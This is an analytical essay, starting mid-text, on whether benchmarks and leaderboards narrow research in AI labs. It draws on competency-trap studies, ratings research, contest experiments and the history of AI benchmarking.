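Kodak is a weaker example of a trapped company than its reputation suggests. Benner and Tushman speculated that Kodak and Polaroid may have responded slowly because they were trying to exploit their expertise in film. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) examined company documents and interviewed 27 people who had made key decisions at Kodak, and found limited evidence of inertia. As early as 1978, Kodak forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. The company invested heavily in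 digital research, sold dozens of digital products and hired two chief executives from digital businesses. It held the largest share of the US digital camera market in the mid-2000s but went bankrupt in 2012.

Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the failure to several conditions that reinforced one another. Until the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders judged digital projects by whether they could match the profits of film. Nobody knew which products customers would want or when they would buy them. Consumer demand for digital cameras took off only in the late 1990s, while film remained highly profitable. As one project after another disappointed, Kodak changed chief executives and strategies, and its employees lost confidence in the company's direction.

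Kodak's case partly resembles a competency trap. Comparing a new business with the profits of a mature one is like comparing a new method's first benchmark scores with those of a method that has already been refined. But Kodak's repeated changes of direction look more like Levinthal and March's failure trap, in which an organization abandons each new idea too soon. Digital photography may also have been a less profitable business than film, in which case no amount of practice would have restored Kodak's former profits.

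Both companies became well known as case studies because they failed, so Denrell's warning about hindsight applies to them. Uotila and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing their companies from a list made in 1989, before anyone knew how those companies would turn out.

### What outside ratings change

ISO 9000 certifies a company's procedures, whereas a leaderboard publicly ranks results. American law school rankings are a closer parallel in this respect, because one magazine, *U.S. News & World Report*, dominates them and puts every accredited school on the same scale. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes schools that celebrate a rise with champagne and bonuses and respond to a fall with emergency meetings. Most educators are critical of how the rankings work but cannot ignore them, because a change in rank affects applications and the opinions of alumni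 and employers.

Sauder and Espeland argue in *The discipline of rankings* that law schools could not satisfy the rankings on paper and carry on teaching as before. The rankings put schools under constant scrutiny and defined what a normal school should look like, so people inside the schools came to see legal education in the same terms. This supports the idea that a public score can influence an organization's work even when its members distrust the score. An AI lab might find it equally hard to limit the influence of leaderboards to its marketing staff.

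The schools responded in large part by trying to improve the figures they reported. When *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association tightened the rules for reporting graduates' jobs, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm, schools looked for other ways to improve their figures. In GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder calls this "a continual game". Such gains are test-specific and do not show that schools overlooked a better way of teaching.

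Environmental ratings have had better results. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) used a major rating agency's expansion of its coverage to compare the environmental performance of more than 650 US companies. The largest improvements came from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied ratings by KLD Research and Analytics, which advised investors on companies' social responsibility. They tracked the pounds of toxic chemicals each company released every year. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, rated companies responded regardless of their grade. In heavily regulated industries, unrated companies also changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their peers.

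A fall in toxic emissions is a real benefit even if a company cut them only to improve its rating. The ratings worked better here partly because researchers could check them against emissions, which matter in themselves. Many AI benchmarks have no such check, since a higher score on a set of questions is useful only if it reflects ability beyond those questions.

Good ratings can also make companies complacent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies with favourable KLD ratings in the early 1990s later performed worse. Together with Chatterji and Toffel's result, this suggests that a public safety rating for AI labs would most improve the weakest labs, starting with the problems that are cheapest to fix. The leading labs might relax, and problems that are expensive to fix might get no more attention than before.

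None of these rating studies measured whether organizations searched for new methods. A company could cut its emissions by refining its usual process or by replacing it, and its total emissions would not show which.

### Separate units for exploration

Benner and Tushman recommend ambidexterity, the ability to explore and exploit at the same time, rather than giving up process management. In the structural version, one unit improves the current business while another explores under different rules, and a shared group of senior managers decides what to pass between them. An AI lab might try this by giving a research group its own computing budget and exempting it from the benchmark targets that apply to the main model.

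The evidence generally favours ambidexterity, the ability to both explore and exploit. He and Wong (2004), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, tested the idea on 206 manufacturing firms and found support for it. Benner and Tushman (2015), in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award*, cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues that found a positive link between ambidexterity and organizational outcomes. The link held across several ways of measuring exploration, exploitation and success, and Benner and Tushman report that it is stronger in uncertain markets.

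A meta-analysis has the same limits as the studies it combines. Quite a few studies in this field rely on surveys of managers, and Ugur and colleagues say the drawbacks of such surveys include subjective judgment and bias from using a single method. Managers of a successful company may remember it as good at everything. A company's success may also come before its investment in both improvement and the search for new methods, since a profitable company can more easily pay for both.

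A positive average is also little help in choosing an arrangement. Researchers have proposed rival approaches, including alternating between exploration and exploitation, letting all employees divide their time between the two, and setting up an independent company. Benner and Tushman think separate units matter most early in a technology's development, before a new project has enough support to compete for resources. They favour an independent company if the old and new activities cannot benefit from each other.

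Kodak had separate digital units from the 1980s onward, so separation alone was not enough. Benner and Tushman call structure necessary but not sufficient, because senior managers must also be able to support two conflicting strategies. Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018), in *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, found that the benefits of ambidexterity depend on circumstances, and that ambidextrous firms also have self-reinforcing tendencies. A lab could therefore become as attached to a particular way of dividing its budget as to a particular method.

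### How far the findings apply to AI labs

The first half of Benner and Tushman's explanation, that uniform routines leave less room for variation, applies only weakly to benchmarks, because a lab that competes on a benchmark can use any method it likes, while a company with an ISO 9000 certificate has to follow its documented procedures. The second half, about the choice of projects, applies more directly. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that a company that manages its patenting by counting patents may get more of them, with each one less innovative. A lab that chooses projects by their expected effect on a score could make the same mistake.

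Patents would be a poor measure of exploration in AI. Ugur and colleagues point out that companies do not patent every invention and that the importance of patents varies between industries. Patents would also miss most of the methods a lab tried briefly and dropped, which matter most for a competency trap. For a closer equivalent of Benner and Tushman's measure, researchers could classify each training run in a lab's internal records by how much it relied on methods the lab had used before. They could then check whether unfamiliar methods became rarer in teams that adopted a benchmark target, compared with similar teams that did not.

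The speed of AI research makes switching to new methods easier in some ways and harder in others. Kodak had to support digital photography for about two decades before consumers wanted it, while an AI lab may learn within months whether a new training method works. The lab therefore doesn't have to support an unproven method for as long, but if methods soon go out of date, it also has less time to recover its investment in switching. Fast change should also shorten competency traps, because a lab cannot rely for decades on a skill that rivals have made obsolete.

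Labs can also learn from exploration done elsewhere more easily than film companies could. Benner and Tushman warned in 2015 that cheap communication had moved much innovation from companies to open communities, and that theories based on the single firm increasingly failed to describe it. An AI lab can read a rival's paper or test a publicly released model without funding the original work, although it would still need practice with the method.

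## Experiments on incentives, feedback and leaderboards

The photography companies that sought ISO 9000 certificates may already have been turning away from new ideas. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work under different rules. They are somewhat less realistic, though, since most participants worked alone, for small prizes, for two weeks or less.

### A contest with hidden and shared code

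*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the experiment that comes closest to a race on a benchmark. Programmers on TopCoder, a platform for coding contests, spent two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing programs to identify the gene segments behind each of 100,000 genomic sequences. The platform automatically scored every program on a combination of accuracy and speed, and contestants could find out how good a program was only by submitting it.

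The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill, took them three at a time, and randomly assigned one to each of three groups. In the first group, everyone's code stayed hidden until the contest ended. In the second, everyone could read and copy each program in the group as soon as its author submitted it. The third, mixed group kept code hidden for one week and shared it the next.

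To measure variety, three experts read all 654 submissions, listed ten basic techniques and recorded which ones each program used. Programs that used the same combination counted as one approach. The contestants tried 56 approaches.

| | Code hidden | Mixed | Code shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
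| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group that shared code tried 30% fewer approaches than the group that hid it, but its best program was much better. Nearly everyone who submitted a program in the shared group had looked at other people's code, and most of their scores climbed together as they built on the leading programs. In the hidden group, people's scores rose and fell largely independently, and people put a lot of work into approaches that never did well. They also reported working longer, an average of 14.1 hours compared with 10.0 in the shared group. Multiplying these averages by the number of people who submitted gives about 650 hours for the hidden group and 330 for the shared group, although only 60% of people reported their hours.

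Sharing did little for the typical contestant. The median score in the shared group was 11, slightly below the hidden group's 13, even though its members could read the leading code. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, noted surprisingly little borrowing and suggested that perhaps only skilled programmers could do it. If so, a published method may mainly help labs that already know enough to use it.

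Some of the lost variety may reflect lower participation. The hidden group produced 27 approaches from 46 people and the shared group 19 from 33, which is almost the same number per person. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out lower effort as the explanation. A concentration index gives better evidence of convergence. It measures the chance that two submissions picked at random (possibly the same one twice) use the same approach, and it was 0.149 in the shared group and 0.099 in the hidden group. Having fewer submissions raises the index slightly, but 99 independent choices made with the hidden group's preferences would give only about 0.105. So people in the shared group do seem to have converged on fewer approaches.

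It is harder to tell whether the shared group crowded onto the right approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the approaches by the best score that anyone achieved with them, and every program in the shared group used an approach from the top half. But this ranking has the same flaw as the comparison in Levitt and March's example, where an office compares a familiar software system with an unfamiliar one. An approach that many people refine together will reach a higher score than one that a single person tries and drops, even if the second has more potential. The shared group may have converged efficiently, or it may have been in a small competency trap. Nobody in the hidden group scored above 71, which suggests that sharing did little harm within the two weeks, but this doesn't show what a neglected approach could have achieved with as much work.

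Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from the better scores. When a problem has several quite different good solutions, they think early sharing could lock people into one of the poorer ones.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the groups also had different prizes. Boudreau and Lakhani set aside half of the shared group's prize money for people whose code others reused, so first place was worth $250 a week instead of $500. This makes it difficult to say how much sharing itself reduced effort, according to Jotwell. Second, each condition ran only once, so one unusually good programmer could have greatly raised a group's best score. The mixed group fell between the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score, which somewhat reduces this concern.

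The mixed group may be the most interesting for anyone who wants both variety and good results. It tried nearly as many approaches as the hidden group, and its median score was about twice that of either other group. Its best program scored well below the shared group's, though the mixed group had only one week to combine its members' findings.

### Seeing scores without seeing methods

A leaderboard shows contestants that a better program exists but not how it works. All three groups in the programming contest had one, because TopCoder insisted on displaying scores and ranks throughout. The groups were randomly assigned different rules for access to other people's code and for dividing the prizes. The contest therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a leaderboard, and it isn't evidence that leaderboards narrow research. If anything, the group whose code stayed hidden is a counterexample,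 since its members watched each other's scores for two weeks and still tried 27 approaches.

The shared group is more like a field in which labs publish their methods or release their models. If the result carries over, labs that announce scores but keep their methods secret would likely differ more from one another than labs that publish, and would waste more effort repeating each other's failures.

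Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, randomized whether contests had a leaderboard. They divided 220 students into 44 contests of five, which ran for ten days on Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests. In each contest, the students competed for a $50 gift card by estimating the missing values of a mathematical function. Half of the contests had a leaderboard and half gave no feedback. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 for those without one, and their best scores were significantly higher.

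This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing rivals' scores, because students without a leaderboard didn't learn their own scores either and so had little reason to try again. Lemus and Marshall also built a statistical model of 57 large Kaggle contests and used it to compare a public leaderboard with showing players only their own scores. In the model, the public leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. It kept strong players in the contest for longer and led weak ones to give up sooner. In about a fifth of the contests, it made the best score worse.

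Neither study measured how varied the entries were. Lemus and Marshall treat the number of submissions as a proxy for variety, but Boudreau and Lakhani's figures suggest it is a poor one. Their hidden group made more than three times as many submissions as the shared group but tried only 42% more approaches. The Kaggle model also assumes that each player's scores come from a fixed distribution, so players neither improve with practice nor choose between methods. The model can therefore show that a leaderboard makes people work harder, but not whether they keep refining what they already know.

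Logo design contests provide some evidence on that question. A client describes what it wants, designers submit entries, and the client awards a prize for the entry it likes best. *Performance feedback in competitive product development* (Gross, 2017) studied 4,294 of these contests and found that feedback reduced participation but improved the quality of later submissions. In a separate study, Gross measured how original the designs were. As competition intensified, designers moved from adjusting their earlier work to trying new ideas, but when competition became heavy, they stopped putting effort into the contest.

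The second study partly supports March's argument that a race for first place encourages unusual methods. It also adds a limit missing from his model, in which competitors never drop out. If the same holds for AI labs, a close race would produce the most exploration, and a lab with little hope of catching up would put its money elsewhere. However, a lab that abandons its usual training method may lose years of accumulated practice, whereas a designer who abandons one idea for a logo can use all their drawing skill on the next. The lab therefore has more reason to keep adjusting its existing method.

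Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 TopCoder contests on 645 problems, where different numbers of people had competed on the same problem. Adding competitors generally lowered performance, because each person had less chance of winning and so less reason to try. But it also raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution, especially on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where nobody could be sure in advance which approach would work.

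Much AI research is uncertain in this way, so a field with many labs could keep finding new methods even if each lab had a narrow programme. But the labs would have to choose their approaches independently, and the programming contest suggests that they do so less once they can copy one another. The timing of feedback may offer a compromise. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that a designer who wants the most total effort should withhold feedback early and later announce successes as they happen. The mixed group followed a similar schedule for sharing code, although its members could see scores from the start.

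### Pay that tolerates early failure

A leaderboard can also affect research through how a lab rewards its staff. If a lab judges a team by its benchmark score every month, the team is penalized for trying a method that starts badly, even if the method would later be better. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, reproduced this situation in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

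Each subject ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, where customers wanted a cheaper, sweeter, pink drink. Subjects who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices to match the old profit. In competency trap terms, the business district was the incumbent method and the school was a challenger that had more potential but did worse at first.

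Ederer and Manso assigned subjects at random to different pay rules. Payment was in francs, an experimental currency worth one cent each.

| Pay rule | Subjects | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| As above, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
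| As above, with a payment of 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

Subjects did best when their pay depended on their later results but not their early ones. In the first ten rounds, they chose a location outside the business district 82% of the time, compared with 51% for those who earned a share of profits throughout. A fixed wage also let people fail without losing pay, but it gave them no reason to work carefully. In that group, 55% kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits. The gap between the fixed wage and a share of profits throughout is less certain than the others. Its p-value is about 0.09, which means that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the two pay schemes had the same effect.

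The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of delayed pay. Subjects could reach 800 francs by following the previous manager's recipe, so the threshold mainly threatened those who tried something else. A lab creates a similar threat when it cancels any project that hasn't reached a certain benchmark score by a certain date. The payment for those who failed, similar to a corporate golden parachute, restored part of the exploration. A lab's equivalent might be a promise that researchers on a cancelled project will keep their jobs and some of their computing budget.

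Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploration would be profitable. If the business district had been the best location, the same delayed-pay rule would have encouraged people to waste ten rounds looking elsewhere. The results therefore show that pay affects how much people explore, but not whether a real organization explores too little. The subjects also had no skill of their own to lose, because they got the old recipe from a letter. A team that had spent three years perfecting the recipe might have been even less willing to abandon it.

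In the same study, Ederer and Manso ran a second game about prospecting for gold, and pay that tolerated early failure again did better than a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) registers a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026, the registration still listed the trial as running.

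### Longer grants for biologists

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for the same effect among working scientists by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports researchers for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. It encourages them to take risks and lets them change direction freely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly supports specific projects for three to five years, and its reviewers want to see preliminary results before they approve a project.

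The institute did tolerate early failure. It ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. A researcher's achievements improved the odds of renewal at the second review but made no clear difference at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 researchers whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on NIH grants. Because the scientists were not assigned to these groups at random, the team dropped people in either group who had no counterpart in the other, then gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records made them likely candidates for an appointment.

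In the study's preferred estimate, the institute's researchers published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Their topics were newer, and they moved further from their own earlier subjects. They also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before their appointment.

The flops are weaker evidence of riskier bets than they first appear, though Azoulay and colleagues interpret them that way. Scientists who publish 39% more papers would be expected to have about 39% more flops, so the share of papers that flopped may not have changed. This comparison is approximate because the two estimates come from different methods. The number of most successful papers nearly doubled, which is better evidence because it far exceeds the growth in total output.

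For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the institute's researchers pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the programme by its first three years would have concluded that it had no effect. AI methods may show results faster than biological ones, but a lab could make the same mistake by judging an exploratory group too early.

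Money may also explain the difference, since the institute's researchers had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. They also received better feedback from reviewers, and their prestige may have attracted better students. Even with careful matching, the institute's judges may have recognized people who were about to branch out anyway. The study fits the lemonade experiment well, but it cannot separate the effect of patience from these other factors. It also covered only elite researchers, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that such a programme could easily be extended to ordinary ones.

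### From small contests to large labs

The result most likely to hold in an AI lab is that people explore less when their early results count against them. It appears under random assignment in the lemonade game, and the biologists' careers are consistent with it over more than a decade. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the gap between 40% and 80% depends on how much more profitable Ederer and Manso made the school, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a training method.

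Effects on effort should carry over less well to labs. Of the 733 people who signed up for the programming contest, 611 never submitted anything, and they lost nothing by dropping out. Engineers at a lab have salaries and managers, so a change in leaderboard rules is unlikely to make most of them stop work, though it may change what their managers ask them to do.

None of these studies followed people long enough, or closely enough, to observe a competency trap directly. A trap develops as people build up skill with one method, and the randomized contests lasted two weeks at most. The Kaggle contests that Lemus and Marshall modelled ran for about 82 days on average, but the data included scores but not methods. Contestants could also switch methods by rewriting a program in a few evenings, whereas changing a lab's main training method may mean replacing software, data and habits that many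 teams depend on. These experiments therefore tend to understate how much accumulated skill keeps a lab using its current method.

A lab's size could widen or narrow the range of approaches it tries. A lab with thousands of staff can pursue several approaches at once, and can judge an exploratory team over two years while judging the team behind its main model every month, whereas a lone contestant has to choose between approaches. But colleagues within a lab can usually read each other's code, which puts them in the same position as the shared group. If they respond as the contestants did, they will quickly converge on whatever currently scores best. Labs that hide their methods from rivals could then differ a good deal from each other while each tries fewer approaches internally, and a study that compared only their released models would miss this narrowing.

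In the contests and the lemonade game, the scored task was the whole job, so participants had no other work to neglect. Azoulay and colleagues cite the economist Bengt Holmström's argument that strong rewards for measured work draw people away from work that is harder to measure, which is a reason to pay a fixed salary where both matter. This is close to the worry about safety in AI labs, but none of these experiments tested it. A researcher could test it by giving teams two tasks, one with a public score and one that only a slow expert review could judge, and recording how they divided their time before and after the score became visible.

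## Histories and interviews: how benchmarks chose among AI methods

The contests in the experiments ended within weeks, too soon for a competency trap to form. AI research is about seventy years old and has changed its main method several times, so its history can show whether benchmarks helped the better method or held it back. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how researchers and funders judged AI methods from 1956 to 2021.

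The history draws on interviews with 45 people, including the US officials who introduced benchmarks, industry researchers behind major algorithms, and critics of deep learning. Many leading figures of the early decades had died, so for that period it relies on interviews with people who had trained in their groups, and on archives and old editorials. It also uses a keyword search for five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues, dated 1993 to 2018. The first benchmark contest took place in 1987, before the earliest of these papers, so the paper counts can't show whether the field was more varied before benchmarks. The history relies on memories and documents for that comparison.

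### From reputation to scores

Early AI researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build. Some wrote programs that reasoned by logical rules, some imitated human problem-solving, and a few built neural networks, loosely modelled on brain cells. They had no common test and mostly demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles. The main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a few elite groups two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched for nervous speakers and for how other grant holders in the room reacted.

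In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules specialists had written by hand. These did well on narrow tasks but failed on ambitious ones such as medical diagnosis, and much of the field's funding disappeared.

In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had not heard before, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The hidden Markov model used statistics to estimate the most probable words, and it won easily against a larger field the following year.

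Researchers had known about hidden Markov models since the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the models as "dumb engineering". In this case, a benchmark helped the models succeed after expert opinion had held them back. The linguists may have been partly right at first, though, since computers had only recently become powerful enough to train such models.

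Benchmarks then spread to other areas without making the field uniform. For about 25 years, several families of methods rose and fell in popularity. Koch and Peterson attribute this to limited data and computing power, which kept the families fairly close in accuracy, and to reviewers who also cared about qualities besides accuracy. For example, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could get credit for learning from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have since largely replaced these plots.

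The variety ended after 2012, when a deep learning system won a prominent image-recognition contest and companies such as Google and Facebook began to invest heavily in deep learning. The companies had far more data and computing power than universities, and deep learning kept improving as researchers used more of both.

### Faster and narrower

Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of the fastest progress in AI's history, but argue that it also discouraged work on anything except scaling, which means building larger networks and training them on more data. When a researcher needs a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method must beat the best existing score.

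Interviewees at Apple, Google and Microsoft described similar caution in large companies. A principal scientist at Apple said that adding data and computing power at least guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. March likewise argued that organizations drift toward exploitation because its returns are more certain.

The claim about progress is hard to test, because chips and datasets also improved greatly over the same years and there is no AI field without benchmarks to compare against. Paper counts support the claim about narrowness. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson treat this as a decline, since the field as a whole was growing. But in a competency trap, a competing method is held back by lack of practice, and researchers were still gaining practice with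 the other methods as they published on them, so those methods were falling behind deep learning but had not been abandoned.

The timing also suggests that benchmarks could not have narrowed the field by themselves, since 25 years passed between the first contest and the dominance of deep learning. Koch and Peterson acknowledge other causes. In the abstract they posted in April 2024, they traced AI's "monoculture", their word for a field with a single approach, to the new way of measuring progress in the 1980s. The revised abstract, under the title *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more emphasis on the relationship between benchmarks and large networks, which it describes as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and because these networks are so hard to explain, reviewers have little except scores to judge them by. This account fits the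 long delay better than the stronger claim in the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a summary of Koch's research, that the move from peer review to benchmarks was pivotal.

Both versions keep the double conclusion, but neither identifies a more accurate method that the field neglected. The neglected methods had other strengths, such as being easier to explain or needing less data and electricity, so there is no evidence of a trap here if only accuracy matters. Someone who needs to understand a model's decisions, perhaps for safety, might call deep learning the inferior method, but would still have to show that a more transparent one could have done the same jobs well enough. Koch and Peterson think there is no answer to whether a monoculture is better or worse overall.

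### Three changes of method

Neural networks returned to favour in the late 1980s, after researchers popularized backpropagation, a way to calculate how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. By the early 2000s they had lost ground again, partly to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks for this. They argue that support vector machines looked stronger on the tests of the time, so researchers switched for reasons that were sensible but turned out to be misleading.

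Koch and Peterson's evidence suggests that benchmarks played a smaller role. They describe the rival methods as reasonably close in accuracy, and say that support vector machines also appealed to researchers because they came with mathematical guarantees, which neural networks lacked. Training a neural network could end in a poor solution, so it took repeated attempts and much manual adjustment. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who had worked on training support vector machines efficiently, recalled in 2017 that a "rigor police" at NeurIPS, a leading conference, had kept them honest ten years earlier. If a preference for theory helped push neural networks aside, stronger peer review would not have protected them.

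Neural networks also lacked the computing power and data they needed. In 2007, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics cards could greatly speed up neural network training. ImageNet was first published in 2009 and had 1.3 million labelled images by the 2012 contest. Before 2009, a lab that preferred support vector machines was probably making the right choice with what it had, so a competency trap could have lasted a few years at most. Benchmarks may still have delayed neural networks, because most were too small to show the advantage of a method that needs a lot of data.

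The 2012 ImageNet contest then revealed that advantage very quickly. The winning network, AlexNet, had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, but was much larger. LeNet had three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Researchers could see that it had won without finding the method elegant or understanding why it worked. They then switched rapidly, as the practice model predicts when a challenger is clearly better from the start.

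A contest that leads a field to abandon one method may also commit it to the next. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, says that other designs, which were easier to explain and needed much less computing, could have produced the same improvement in 2012. He suggests that if someone had entered one of them, it might have attracted the investment that went to deep learning. Koch and Peterson disagree, arguing that other families of methods couldn't make as much use of graphics cards and large datasets.

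Even if Donoho is right that another design could have matched AlexNet in 2012, deep learning was a competency trap only if that design would have improved more with the same investment. Donoho thinks it might have kept pace because earlier contests on fingerprints, faces and speech drove sustained improvement in quite different technologies. That history makes it plausible that a rival would also have succeeded, but gives no reason to expect that it would have done better. The 2012 benchmark revealed deep learning as a challenger, though it may have delayed other challengers.

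Neural methods took longer to overtake the established approach in machine translation. Lotfi and colleagues trace neural translation back to at least 1997, but statistical systems, which learned how words and phrases correspond from large collections of translated text, remained dominant until about 2014. Existing benchmarks and software suited the statistical systems, and a neural system had to match years of refinement to look competitive. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks can delay a new method until it is good enough to win at its first serious attempt. They don't claim that benchmarks blocked neural translation, since benchmark results eventually confirmed that it was better.

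This looks like a competency trap, but the length of the delay is uncertain. Neural translation may have been impractical for about ten of the 17 years between 1997 and 2014, before Ng's demonstration with graphics cards. That leaves at most about seven years in which researchers might have switched earlier, and neural networks needed better training methods in that period too. To estimate how much of the delay benchmarks caused, we would need to know how far behind the early neural systems scored, how much work had gone into them, and whether funders rejected them because of their scores. Lotfi and colleagues report none of this. Benchmarks plausibly delayed neural translation, but they did eventually show that it was competitive.

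### Ideas whose value comes later

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi and colleagues use these episodes to argue more broadly that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for work to survive when its value is indirect or comes later. Exaptation is a term from biology for a feature that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, once belonged to the jaw. Ideas can also become useful in new ways, but only if someone preserves them until then.

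Nobody in AI could have set a benchmark for backpropagation in advance, because nobody knew that the field needed it. Its mathematics appeared in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics. AI researchers popularized it more than a decade later.

The example also shows that good ideas can go unadopted for a long time even without benchmarks. Backpropagation spent those years in a period when, according to Koch and Peterson, research was judged loosely. Neural networks had fallen out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a harsh book that proved the simple networks of the time could not solve certain problems. They stayed out of favour until the late 1980s, about as long as neural translation later had to wait under benchmarks.

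Two further examples fit the argument imperfectly. In 2014, the inventors of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods. A reviewer doubted that their paper was strong enough for the conference, but it was accepted, which suggests that even then a record score wasn't always necessary. Lotfi and colleagues also credit the idea of attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others and underlies today's language models, to researchers in computational linguistics, a community with its own standards. But that community had adopted benchmarks early, so benchmarks and new ideas evidently coexisted there.

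Lotfi and colleagues' argument about safety depends less on these histories, because it rests on the lack of agreed standards for judging safety. Early researchers could set aside the question of what intelligence is, because tasks such as recognizing objects or playing Go have correct answers or fixed rules. Lotfi and colleagues see no similar way to avoid defining safety, and cite work on fairness in which researchers proved that several reasonable definitions cannot all be satisfied at once.

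The fairness result also supports measurement, since researchers could not prove that the definitions conflicted until someone had written them down precisely. Capability and safety are also less clearly separate than the argument requires. Some safety questions have definite answers, such as whether a model reports a flaw that testers have hidden in some code. Many capability rankings depend on judging which chatbot's reply is better, a question that often has no definite answer. Shared tests should work best where people can check the answers, in safety as in other areas.

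The first speech contests show that a crude measure can be useful. Counting correct words ignored which words mattered but still separated the two methods. A crude safety measure is riskier because users notice bad transcription straight away, whereas a model that passes a poor safety test might do harm before anyone finds the fault.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers under several sets of criteria and accept the best from each, choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and protect unproven work for a limited time. They say that the field may be discarding what it most needs, and that if they are wrong, these changes would cause some inefficiency. But the inefficiency could be considerable. Before 1987, DARPA protected unproven work generously, and the field had difficulty telling which of it was good.

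### The case for shared tests

In defending benchmarks, Donoho attributes AI's rapid progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on a common task with a public score. Anyone can then take the best method, alter it and find out within hours whether the change helps. Outsiders don't need a reputation or a theory to be taken seriously. The hidden Markov model and AlexNet both benefited from this. The AI company DeepMind also benefited when it entered a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins and effectively solved the task, though it had far more computing power than most outsiders could afford.

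All three practices matter to Donoho. If competitors keep their methods secret, he says, others learn who won without learning why, and the winning entry may be a collection of random adjustments that happened to score well. He complains that most large AI companies no longer share their data or models. His defence therefore applies better to open research than to competition between closed labs.

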